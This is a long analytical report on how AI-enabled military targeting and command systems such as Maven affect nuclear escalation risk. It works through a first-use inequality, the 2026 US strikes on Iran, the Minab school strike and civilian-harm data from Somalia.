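# How AI in Multi-Domain Military Operations Affects Nuclear Stability

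## Strategic stability and the reasons a state might use nuclear weapons first

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, pick out targets, guide drones and suggest plans. Most of this work supports conventional (non-nuclear) war. A growing share of it supports multi-domain operations, which commanders plan and run together across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the information sphere. But nuclear-armed states often rely on the same satellites, radars and aircraft for both conventional and nuclear operations. An AI system with no link to nuclear weapons can therefore change what a leader believes and stands to lose when nuclear use becomes a real option in a crisis.

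Ukraine's Operation Spider Web in June 2025 illustrates how a state without nuclear weapons, fighting a conventional war, can weaken the nuclear forces of a state with thousands of them. Ukraine sent 117 drones, trained with AI and costing at most a few thousand dollars each, against airfields across Russia. Their apparent targets were the long-range aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at Ukraine. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) reports that an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers they disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but Russian officials did not, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

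Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) note in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). These promises address who decides but do little about the circumstances in which they decide, which conventional forces and their AI can change considerably.

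### Strategic stability and second-strike capability

Strategists took the word "stability" from physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance, as the economist Thomas Schelling recalls in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). The disturbance that worried Schelling's generation was surprise attack. In the early 1950s the United States planned to move its bombers to overseas bases before a war and park them close together, within Soviet reach. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent there, so moving them would have given the Soviet Union a reason to attack.

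Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second". Second-strike capability, as the term is now used, is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its target. Even a submarine that nobody can find deters little if it cannot receive the order to retaliate. Second-strike capability therefore depends on weapons and on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the warning sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state controls its nuclear forces.

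Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and the means of commanding them. If it succeeds, the opponent has no secure second strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called the nuclear balance stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. This test leads to some uncomfortable preferences. Schelling counted a missile that can destroy a city but cannot hit a protected missile silo as defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. A missile accurate enough to destroy silos does give its owner a reason, as does a weapon so exposed that its owner must fire it early or lose it. Schelling also thought the United States had to look hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that the problem had no solution.

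Smaller arsenals do not always make the balance safer. In Schelling's example, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate effectively. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. A larger starting force is therefore harder to disarm by cheating on a treaty or by a sudden build-up.

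### How wide the definition should be

Governments use "strategic stability" loosely. James Acton, writing in Colby and Gerson's volume, cites the American arms negotiator Edward Warner, who found people using the term for anything from nuclear incentives to peaceful and harmonious relations in general. In Warner's narrowest sense, it means the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and to build up nuclear forces (arms-race stability). Washington and Moscow once agreed on a similar definition. Their joint statement of June 1990, which Arbatov (2022) quotes, described stability as "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike".

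Acton defines stability even more narrowly. He considers a deterrent relationship stable if neither side sees a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. "Posture" covers everything from firing a weapon to designing a new one, so Acton treats crisis instability and arms racing as one problem on different timescales. Within hours or days, a state that fears a first strike can put its forces on alert, as China did in October 1969 when Defence Minister Lin Biao feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Within months, it can move weapons it already has. Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962, apparently partly because he had learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Over years, a state can build mobile missiles and submarines.

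Acton's definition excludes nuclear use for any motive other than fear of a nuclear attack, including the wish to avert a conventional defeat. He gives two reasons. First, the motives require different remedies. Better-protected missiles and better warning reassure a leader who fears a nuclear attack, but they do nothing for one whose army is collapsing. Second, reducing one motive can strengthen the other. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike because they expect the worry to discourage nuclear blackmail by a state that is losing a war. They accept that the same worry puts more pressure on that state to fire early.

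Acton's definition is probably better for comparing nuclear arsenals, but it is too narrow for studying AI in conventional war, where better forces may cause one side to lose sooner. Warner's definition also covers the losing side, and it is just as clear as long as the analysis separates the fear of nuclear attack from the fear of defeat.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

SIPRI classifies the ways a conventional conflict can become nuclear by what the actors intended. In deliberate escalation, a state intends to intensify the conflict, as when a government close to defeat fires one nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not expect to cross the opponent's threshold. It might jam a satellite to blind an enemy's artillery without realising that the enemy also depends on that satellite for warning of nuclear attack.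 Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised acts, such as a crew launching a missile without orders.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, points out that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. History therefore gives little support to the idea, which these categories can suggest, that nuclear war would most likely begin by mishap. This objection applies less to inadvertent escalation than to accidental escalation, because leaders make choices throughout inadvertent escalation. One leader orders a strike and misjudges how it will look. Another sees what looks like a nuclear threat and has to decide whether to wait, and this second decision is the one that needs explaining.

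### The first-use condition

Schelling used the example of a burglary to explain how fear of attack can lead a state to strike first even if neither side wants war. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and each then has a reason to shoot first in self-defence. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

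A simple inequality, the first-use condition, shows how strong the fear must be before it tips the decision. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for a real leader. The idea goes back to Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a short RAND paper that compared striking with waiting and worked out a "critical risk", the likelihood of enemy attack at which the two look equally good. Stated in losses, with 100 as the worst outcome the leader can imagine, the comparison needs four quantities:

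- q is the leader's belief, between 0 and 1, that a nuclear attack is coming.
- A is the loss the leader expects after going first, mainly from whatever the opponent can still fire back.
- B is the loss if the opponent strikes first.
- C is the loss from waiting when no nuclear attack comes, for instance through conventional defeat or the gradual destruction of the arsenal by conventional weapons.

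Going first costs A. Waiting costs B with probability q and C with probability 1 − q, which makes an expected loss of qB + (1 − q)C. Going first therefore looks less bad when A is smaller than that sum. If B is larger than A and A is larger than C, rearranging gives:

q > (A − C) / (B − C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Below it the leader does better to wait.

| Situation | A | B | C | Threshold for q |
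|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arsenals can survive an attack | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A first strike would destroy most of the opponent's weapons | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The same, and the leader is losing a conventional war | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0.125 |
| The same, and waiting costs more than going first | 30 | 100 | 40 | None: going first looks better at any q |

In the top row, a leader would have to be 90 percent sure of an incoming attack before firing made sense, because firing first saves so little. If a first strike would remove most of the retaliation, the threshold falls to 30 percent. If a conventional war is also going badly, it falls to one chance in eight, even though a nuclear attack is no more likely. In the bottom row, C exceeds A, so the leader has a reason to go first even when certain that no attack is coming.

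The effect of C on the threshold also depends on A. Raising C from 0 to 20 cuts the threshold by more than half when A is 30, but lowers it only from 0.9 to 0.875 when A is 90. On these figures, a conventional setback is far more dangerous when a leader thinks a first strike would work than when the leader expects full retaliation either way.

Schelling also wrote this test as betting odds. The odds of an attack have to exceed the loss from striking needlessly divided by the loss from waiting when an attack is coming, or (A − C) / (B − A). For the top three rows, the thresholds are 9 to 1, 3 to 7 and 1 to 7.

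A leader need not be reckless to use nuclear weapons first. Wohlstetter's RAND paper describes deterrence as "a matter of comparative risks" and lists circumstances in which a sensible Soviet government might have judged a surprise attack to be the smaller risk. Two of these, disastrous defeat in a peripheral war and the loss of key satellite states with revolt spreading, belong under C. Another, fear of an American attack, corresponds to q.

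Ellsberg used the comparison to criticise a plan to strengthen deterrence by placing unprotected American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could have destroyed these missiles in a first strike, so they would hardly have raised the Soviet Union's A, but they would have sharply raised its B, the damage from an American first strike. To use invented figures, if A rose from 60 to 62 and B from 80 to 100 while C stayed at 0, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.62. Soviet leaders' q would also have risen, because they would have noticed that the United States now had more to gain from going first. Ellsberg preferred submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles, because these raise the opponent's A towards B and so move the threshold towards 1.

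### How fear feeds on fear

Each side's q depends partly on its guess about the other side's q, but Schelling found that small suspicions do not always grow into large ones. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being the victim of surprise −0.5. Each player also has some known chance of attacking irrationally. If the players are calm and fully informed, they either both wait or both attack, depending on that chance. If it is 20 percent on both sides, both wait and the fear does not build. If it exceeds 50 percent for either player, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first attacks because it expects this.

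Fear does compound when those assumptions fail. Nervous people become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened, and the other side can see this. Warning systems can produce a similar spiral even among calm people. Every system needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to signal an attack. A looser rule misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. If each side loosens its rule when danger grows, each becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other a reason to loosen its own rule further.

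### What the condition leaves out

Four numbers cannot capture this decision. They leave out the nuclear taboo (the strong norm against any use of nuclear weapons that has developed since 1945) and the moral restraint of a leader who would refuse to kill millions whatever the result of the calculation. One could add both to A as further losses, but a leader who regards using nuclear weapons as unthinkable is not really weighing it, so the condition overstates the danger that such a leader would use them first.

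The inequality also fits limited nuclear use badly, because it compares waiting with a large strike meant to disarm the opponent. In 2013, Acton thought a frightened state was much more likely to use a few weapons to scare its enemy into backing down. He noted that in a war with the United States, only Russia came anywhere near being able to attempt the large strike. A limited strike has its own A, which depends on how the enemy reacts, and that reaction may be the hardest quantity to estimate.

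A decision to pre-empt also depends on the quality of the estimates behind it. Acton points out that emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication all affect such decisions, and that Cold War modellers neglected these factors because they were hard to quantify. Ellsberg had conceded much of this in 1960, when he described his framework as "at most" a machine "for asking useful questions". He wrote that some risk of attack would remain even if the calculations favoured waiting, because one side might misjudge the other's calculations, circumstances might change, and governments sometimes act on impulse or lose control of subordinates.

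First use can also be hard to distinguish from retaliation. Some states can launch on warning, after their sensors indicate an attack but before it lands. A leader who does so believes that q is close to 1. If the warning is false, the launch is first use, even though the leader intended it as retaliation.

### Where AI enters the calculation

Nobody can yet estimate the four quantities from experience with AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that there is too little evidence for an empirical assessment, mainly because states have only begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain. He expects a state's confidence in its second-strike forces to matter most, because a more confident state has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. Even without estimates, the condition can show which quantity each effect of AI would change.

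| Mechanism | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Warning of attack, and machine advice to leaders | q |
| The hunt for nuclear forces (counterforce) | A and B |
| The conventional balance | C |
| Attacks on shared systems | C |
| Speed | The time available to correct q |

Warning and advice affect a state's belief, q. They can raise or lower it, and make it more or less accurate. Counterforce affects the losses, A and B. A state that gets better at finding its opponent's weapons lowers its own A and raises the opponent's B.

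The conventional balance and attacks on shared systems both affect how much a leader loses by holding back. Shared systems are the satellites, radars, networks, bases and weapons that serve both conventional and nuclear missions. A state that is losing them may expect to be unable to retaliate later, which raises C. It may also interpret the attacks as the start of a nuclear strike, which raises q.

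Speed takes away a leader's chance to check a second sensor, telephone the other capital or wait to see whether a reported missile arrives. A leader with ten minutes to decide can start a war over a mistaken belief that he or she would have dropped within the hour, even if speed changes none of the losses.

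## How AI-enabled command works across domains

AI affects these quantities mostly through command systems that armed forces built for conventional war. AI-enabled command uses AI to combine data, identify targets, propose actions and assign forces, with people approving at set points. Armed forces want it because they collect far more images, radar tracks and intercepted signals than their staff can examine. They also want it because the sensor that spots a target often belongs to a different service from the weapon best placed to hit it.

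### Joining the services' networks

A submarine, an army rocket battery and a fighter aircraft may all be within range of the same radar station. But their services bought their networks separately, so for decades staff officers passed information between them by telephone or retyped it. The United States is trying to end this with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Joint" means that it spans the US services, and "combined" means that it includes allies. Under CJADC2, the Army runs Project Convergence, the Navy runs Project Overmatch and the Air Force runs its Advanced Battle Management System, and common data standards and software tie these projects together. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that a first basic version was working.

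NATO's concept of multi-domain operations also includes coordination with civilian bodies. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of the American Maven software for its operational headquarters. China's armed forces call their equivalent concept multi-domain precision warfare. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power, it would use big data and AI to find weak points in the network that connects American forces, then strike them from several domains at once. The United States and China therefore both plan to fight through a network and to attack the other's, which becomes a nuclear problem wherever nuclear forces depend on the same links.

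### One target through the chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. Suppose a lorry carrying a ballistic missile leaves its shelter during a conventional war.

The first step is to detect the target. A radar satellite passes overhead, a drone films the road and a listening post picks up a radio call. People decide which areas to watch, and software can redirect a sensor when another one detects something. Most errors at this stage are gaps in coverage, such as a satellite passing an hour too late, but a decoy can also be mistaken for a real lorry.

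Data fusion software then combines the reports, comparing times, positions and signals to work out whether three observations show one lorry or three. Analysts choose which sources feed the system and correct bad matches. The software may merge two vehicles into one or count one vehicle twice. It also cannot use information from databases that are not connected to it.

A computer vision model learns from labelled images to identify objects in new ones. It gives each object a label and a confidence score, and people set the score at which it alerts an analyst. Lowering that threshold reduces the number of missed launchers but produces more false alarms. *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the ministry's Avengers platform identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time, from more than 100,000 video streams a month. That saves analysts a lot of watching,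 but they still have to find the other 30 percent.

A model can also detect an object correctly while people misjudge what it means. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm.

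If the lorry is a launcher, it joins a list of targets that software ranks by criteria commanders have set, such as how dangerous each target is and how soon it will move. A bad weighting pushes the wrong target to the top, and a single score can hide that the evidence behind it is years old. The ranking may also leave out things that are hard to score, such as whether the enemy would take the loss of this launcher for an attack on its nuclear forces.

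The system then proposes a strike, specifying the weapon, launch location, time and expected damage. Planners can change or reject the proposal. Large language models, which generate and summarise text, now help at this stage. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude helped planners sort Maven's information and decide on targets and priorities. A summary can omit a caveat from the original report, and a planner who reads only the summary will not notice.

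Vision of Humanity describes an American procedure in which an officer reviews Maven's recommendation and either authorises the strike or sends it up for further approval. This makes Maven a decision-support system, software that describes a situation, predicts what may follow or recommends what to do, and leaves the decision to a person. The value of that person's approval depends on the time and evidence available. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes per target, enough for a real check if they could look at something beyond the software's own file. Such outside evidence is more important because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

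After approval, software sends the task to a unit, whose crew confirms the order and fires. The lorry may have moved by then, or a bus may have pulled up beside it. The same links can also carry warnings to crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

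The last step in the chain is damage assessment, in which software compares images from before and after a strike and analysts judge whether to strike again. If they record a wrecked decoy as a destroyed launcher, the mistake goes back into the database and distorts the next round of planning. Civilian harm is easily overlooked at this step. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them.

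Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that the danger comes from chaining several flawed algorithms together, so that each builds on the mistakes of the one before. Suppose, using invented figures, that fusion, identification, ranking and proposal are each correct 95 percent of the time and fail independently. All four would then be correct for about 81 percent of targets, leaving about 185 flawed proposals in every 1,000. A reviewer who caught four out of five of those would let 37 through. In practice, the reviewer's failures are unlikely to be independent of the software's, because an officer who sees only the stale record that misled the system will probably catch far fewer flawed proposals.

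### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone video with computer vision. Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, radar, video and text reports on one screen and helps staff identify targets, rank them and plan strikes. The Pentagon's AI chief said the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

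A senior Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and attributed the growth to the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures count people with access, including National Guard staff, so they are a poor measure of how many work on targeting.

The language models inside Maven changed during the same year. Vision of Humanity reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March, after the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer had told a federal court that Maven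 ran a version of xAI's Grok model for missions including targeting and intelligence. When the model changes, staff have to learn again where it tends to go wrong.

Other armed forces report similar time savings. The British Army says AI in its Project Asgard has cut the time for a corps-level battlefield analysis from 72 hours to 60 minutes, according to Army Technology.

### The 2026 war on Iran

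The US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 was the largest public test of AI-enabled command so far. Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that both militaries used Maven (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

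CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) gives Central Command's count after a month as about 12,300. The count passed 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day, so O'Connor is slightly early in putting it at 13,000 by the one-month mark. These totals show how the pace changed when combined with Central Command's figure for the first 48 hours, from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and the count for 11 March in the Philadelphia Inquirer.

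| Date | Targets struck since 28 February | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | more than 1,250 | about 625 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | about 425 |
| 28 March | more than 11,000 | about 320 |
| 6 April | more than 13,000 | about 220 |

If the first day brought more than 1,000 strikes, the second may have added only a few hundred. Planners had probably prepared much of the opening list before the war, so the first day is weak evidence of how fast AI can find new targets. A better measure is the number of "dynamic" targets, which emerged during the fighting and which commanders dealt with at once. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said these made up more than 4,000 of the 13,000, according to LatestLY. That is a little over 100 a day, which is still a lot, but the Pentagon has not published an estimate of how many the same aircraft, missiles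 and staff would have handled without Maven.

O'Connor writes that Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". The war was still going on in late November. Even if AI makes strikes faster, they may not bring victory.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths in March, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later counts were 157, from a UN mission, and 156, including 120 children, from O'Connor. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's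 analysis of satellite images.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school, so this account comes from officials speaking to the press. American media reported some of the findings in September, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relayed them in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*. Intelligence staff had classed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

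CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software, or different people within the same command. Better software might have saved the school if the system failed to warn anyone, but probably not if officials had decided to ignore its warnings. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*.

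AI's role in the strike remains uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true. "Recommended" could mean that a model picked out the building from images, that an algorithm moved an old entry up the list, or only that the screen displayed a record that people had entered years before, which could also have happened with an ordinary database. The evidence so far points mainly to bad records and skipped checks, with AI adding speed and perhaps a false impression that the target had already been checked.

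### The evidence from Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. To investigate this for Airwars, Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
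| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike, calculated from the first two rows, rose by about a third. A rule change could also have caused this smaller rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had demanded near certainty before a strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes.

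The figures therefore do not show that Maven increased civilian deaths, but they are evidence against the claim that it made strikes safer. A large gain in accuracy should have appeared in the figures, unless the looser rules hid it. The 2017 models were also much weaker than those of 2026, so Somalia is better evidence of how an armed force behaves when it gets such a tool than of how well the current tool works.

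### AI inside nuclear command

Nuclear command has relied on automation since the Cold War, and this older automation is easy to mistake for AI. American warning computers, for example, were processing radar and satellite signals long before anyone could use machine learning for the job. In older automation, engineers write the rules, such as which alarm the computer sounds when a sensor registers a certain signal. A machine learning system derives its rules from data, and even its designers may be unable to predict how it will treat a case unlike those it learned from.

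The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, took rule-based automation furthest. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the high command, launch authority passed to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over. In the usual account, the system could not launch the command rockets on its own. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed.

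Machine learning has made much less headway. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one nuclear use they name is cybersecurity for NC3, where AI would help protect the networks but would not influence what passes through them.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has shown interest in going further. In October 2024 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would help leaders to decide but must never decide for them. In the summer of 2026, staff of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discussed their early findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners at the command's annual symposium (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). Neither Cotton's statement nor this discussion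 is evidence that Strategic Command has put a trained model between a warning sensor and the president.

Public evidence on Russia and China is thinner still. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call "a valuable first step". Like other such promises, the agreement does not rule out machine learning in warning, intelligence or planning. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would probably have to steer itself across an ocean because radio hardly penetrates water. The automation is in the delivery vehicle, so it could act only after someone had ordered a launch. Russia has not disclosed whether it involves machine learning.

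Outside NC3, American analysts already use AI to prepare the kind of intelligence on which a president weighing nuclear use would rely.

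## Conventional strength: deterring war and cornering the loser

AI-enabled command can change who wins a conventional war, and that affects both sides' reasons to use nuclear weapons. If faster targeting helps a defender stop an invasion, fewer states will attempt one. But a state that invades anyway and fails may still have nuclear weapons it could use. In the first-use condition, a conventional advantage lowers C (the loss from holding back) for the stronger side and raises it for the weaker side.

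### The case for stronger defences

The stabilising argument starts from deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker in return. Denial is the first element of the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, who co-edited *Strategic Stability*, explained the reasoning in a May speech, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026). He expects a nuclear-armed attacker to seize territory quickly and then threaten escalation against anyone who tries to take it back. Punishment does not remove the occupier, and the side that cares more about the territory can usually bear more pain. Denial defeats the plan by sinking the landing ships or cutting off the troops already ashore.

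AI could help against an invasion fleet, which presents many moving targets at once, because software can match missiles to ships faster than staff officers can. *The First Battle of the Next War*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that was run 24 times. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Faster targeting could make a real difference when losses are that high.

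But the defender's advantage deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, that rivals can observe tanks and the training of ships' crews but can hardly judge from outside how well an AI system works. A defender with better AI might therefore fail to deter a war and then win it. This is the worst combination for nuclear stability, because the attacker starts a war it expects to win and then finds itself losing.

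The second premise is that a defender with strong conventional forces does not need to threaten early nuclear use. The Cold War partly supports this. NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons if it was losing to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The United States later modernised its conventional forces in the Second Offset, which the blogger strategicsimplicity says in *The Incompleteness Theorem* was meant to make a conventional defence of key European territory possible. Washington also refined its limited nuclear options in the same period, so it did not treat conventional strength as a full substitute. After the Cold War, Russia became the weaker side and prepared its own nuclear forces to make up for conventional defeat. Conventional strength may therefore shift reliance on nuclear weapons to the opponent.

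A Taiwan exercise by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, also fits the second premise. It found strong pressure for nuclear use, particularly on the island's American-led defenders, who were acutely short of precision-guided weapons. AI cannot make up for that shortage, and faster targeting may use up the remaining weapons sooner.

The third premise is that precise conventional weapons give leaders options between surrender and nuclear war. A president who can disable one airfield within hours can respond to a limited attack without using nuclear weapons. But the opponent must also see the response as limited. CNAS (2023) describes two Taiwan exercises run by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. Neither team playing China felt a need to use nuclear weapons early, but one later fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at the American island of Guam in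 response to attacks on the Chinese mainland.

### Why a losing state might use nuclear weapons

A government facing defeat in a conventional war over something vital may reach for its nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Vipin Narang calls "asymmetric escalation". The state may hope to frighten its opponent into stopping, or to cripple the forces that are beating it. Caitlin Talmadge's testimony to a US congressional commission, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), gives several examples, including Israel, which considered nuclear use during the 1973 war with Egypt, and Pakistan, which promises it if India invades.

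When the leader sees no sign of a nuclear attack, the first-use condition comes down to comparing A with C. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single nuclear strike has a probability p of producing a ceasefire, at a loss of 10, and otherwise leads to all-out nuclear war, at a loss of 100. Then A is 10p + 100(1 − p), and striking looks better than accepting defeat when:

p > (100 − C) / 90

If defeat means a humiliating withdrawal (C = 40), the leader needs a two-in-three chance that the strike will work. If defeat means overthrow and perhaps death (C = 90), a one-in-nine chance is enough. Political scientists call such a bet "gambling for resurrection".

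CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this gamble by adding nuclear weapons to the Taiwan war game and running it 15 times. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) reports that the clearest risk of first use came from a China team that thought its invasion was failing. China teams typically got ashore, then lost much of their fleet and ran short of supplies. By the third to fifth week they had to choose between a bad settlement, likely defeat and nuclear weapons. Seven teams used them. American nuclear superiority did not deter them, because they thought the United States was unlikely to launch a strategic nuclear attack on China unless it could destroy China's whole arsenal. Three of the 15 games ended in what *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham) calls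 "a nuclear holocaust".

These games are better evidence of when commanders would be tempted to use nuclear weapons than of how often a government would do so. American intelligence staff played China, and the designers cast the players as operational commanders, so the games left out much of the political caution a real leader would bring. Cancian warns against treating the frequency of nuclear use in the games as a probability.

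Cancian writes that Russia seemed on the verge of using nuclear weapons in October 2022, after severe battlefield defeats in Ukraine, but held back. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and Escalation Risks in Europe* (2023) still listed a rapid collapse of Russian forces in Ukraine as a possible incentive for nuclear use. Russia probably held back partly because President Vladimir Putin could lose ground in Ukraine and stay in power. The political scientist Keir Lieber, in *The dangers of nuclear escalation have not receded*, expects much greater danger if Putin sees a threat to his regime. Lieber cites Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, who lost wars to stronger enemies, had no nuclear weapons and died violently.

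### How conventional war creates nuclear pressure

A losing government may also come to fear a nuclear attack that nobody is planning. The political scientist Barry Posen, who wrote the classic account, warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (2014, first published in 1991), he traces this pressure to the way conventional operations and nuclear forces affect each other.

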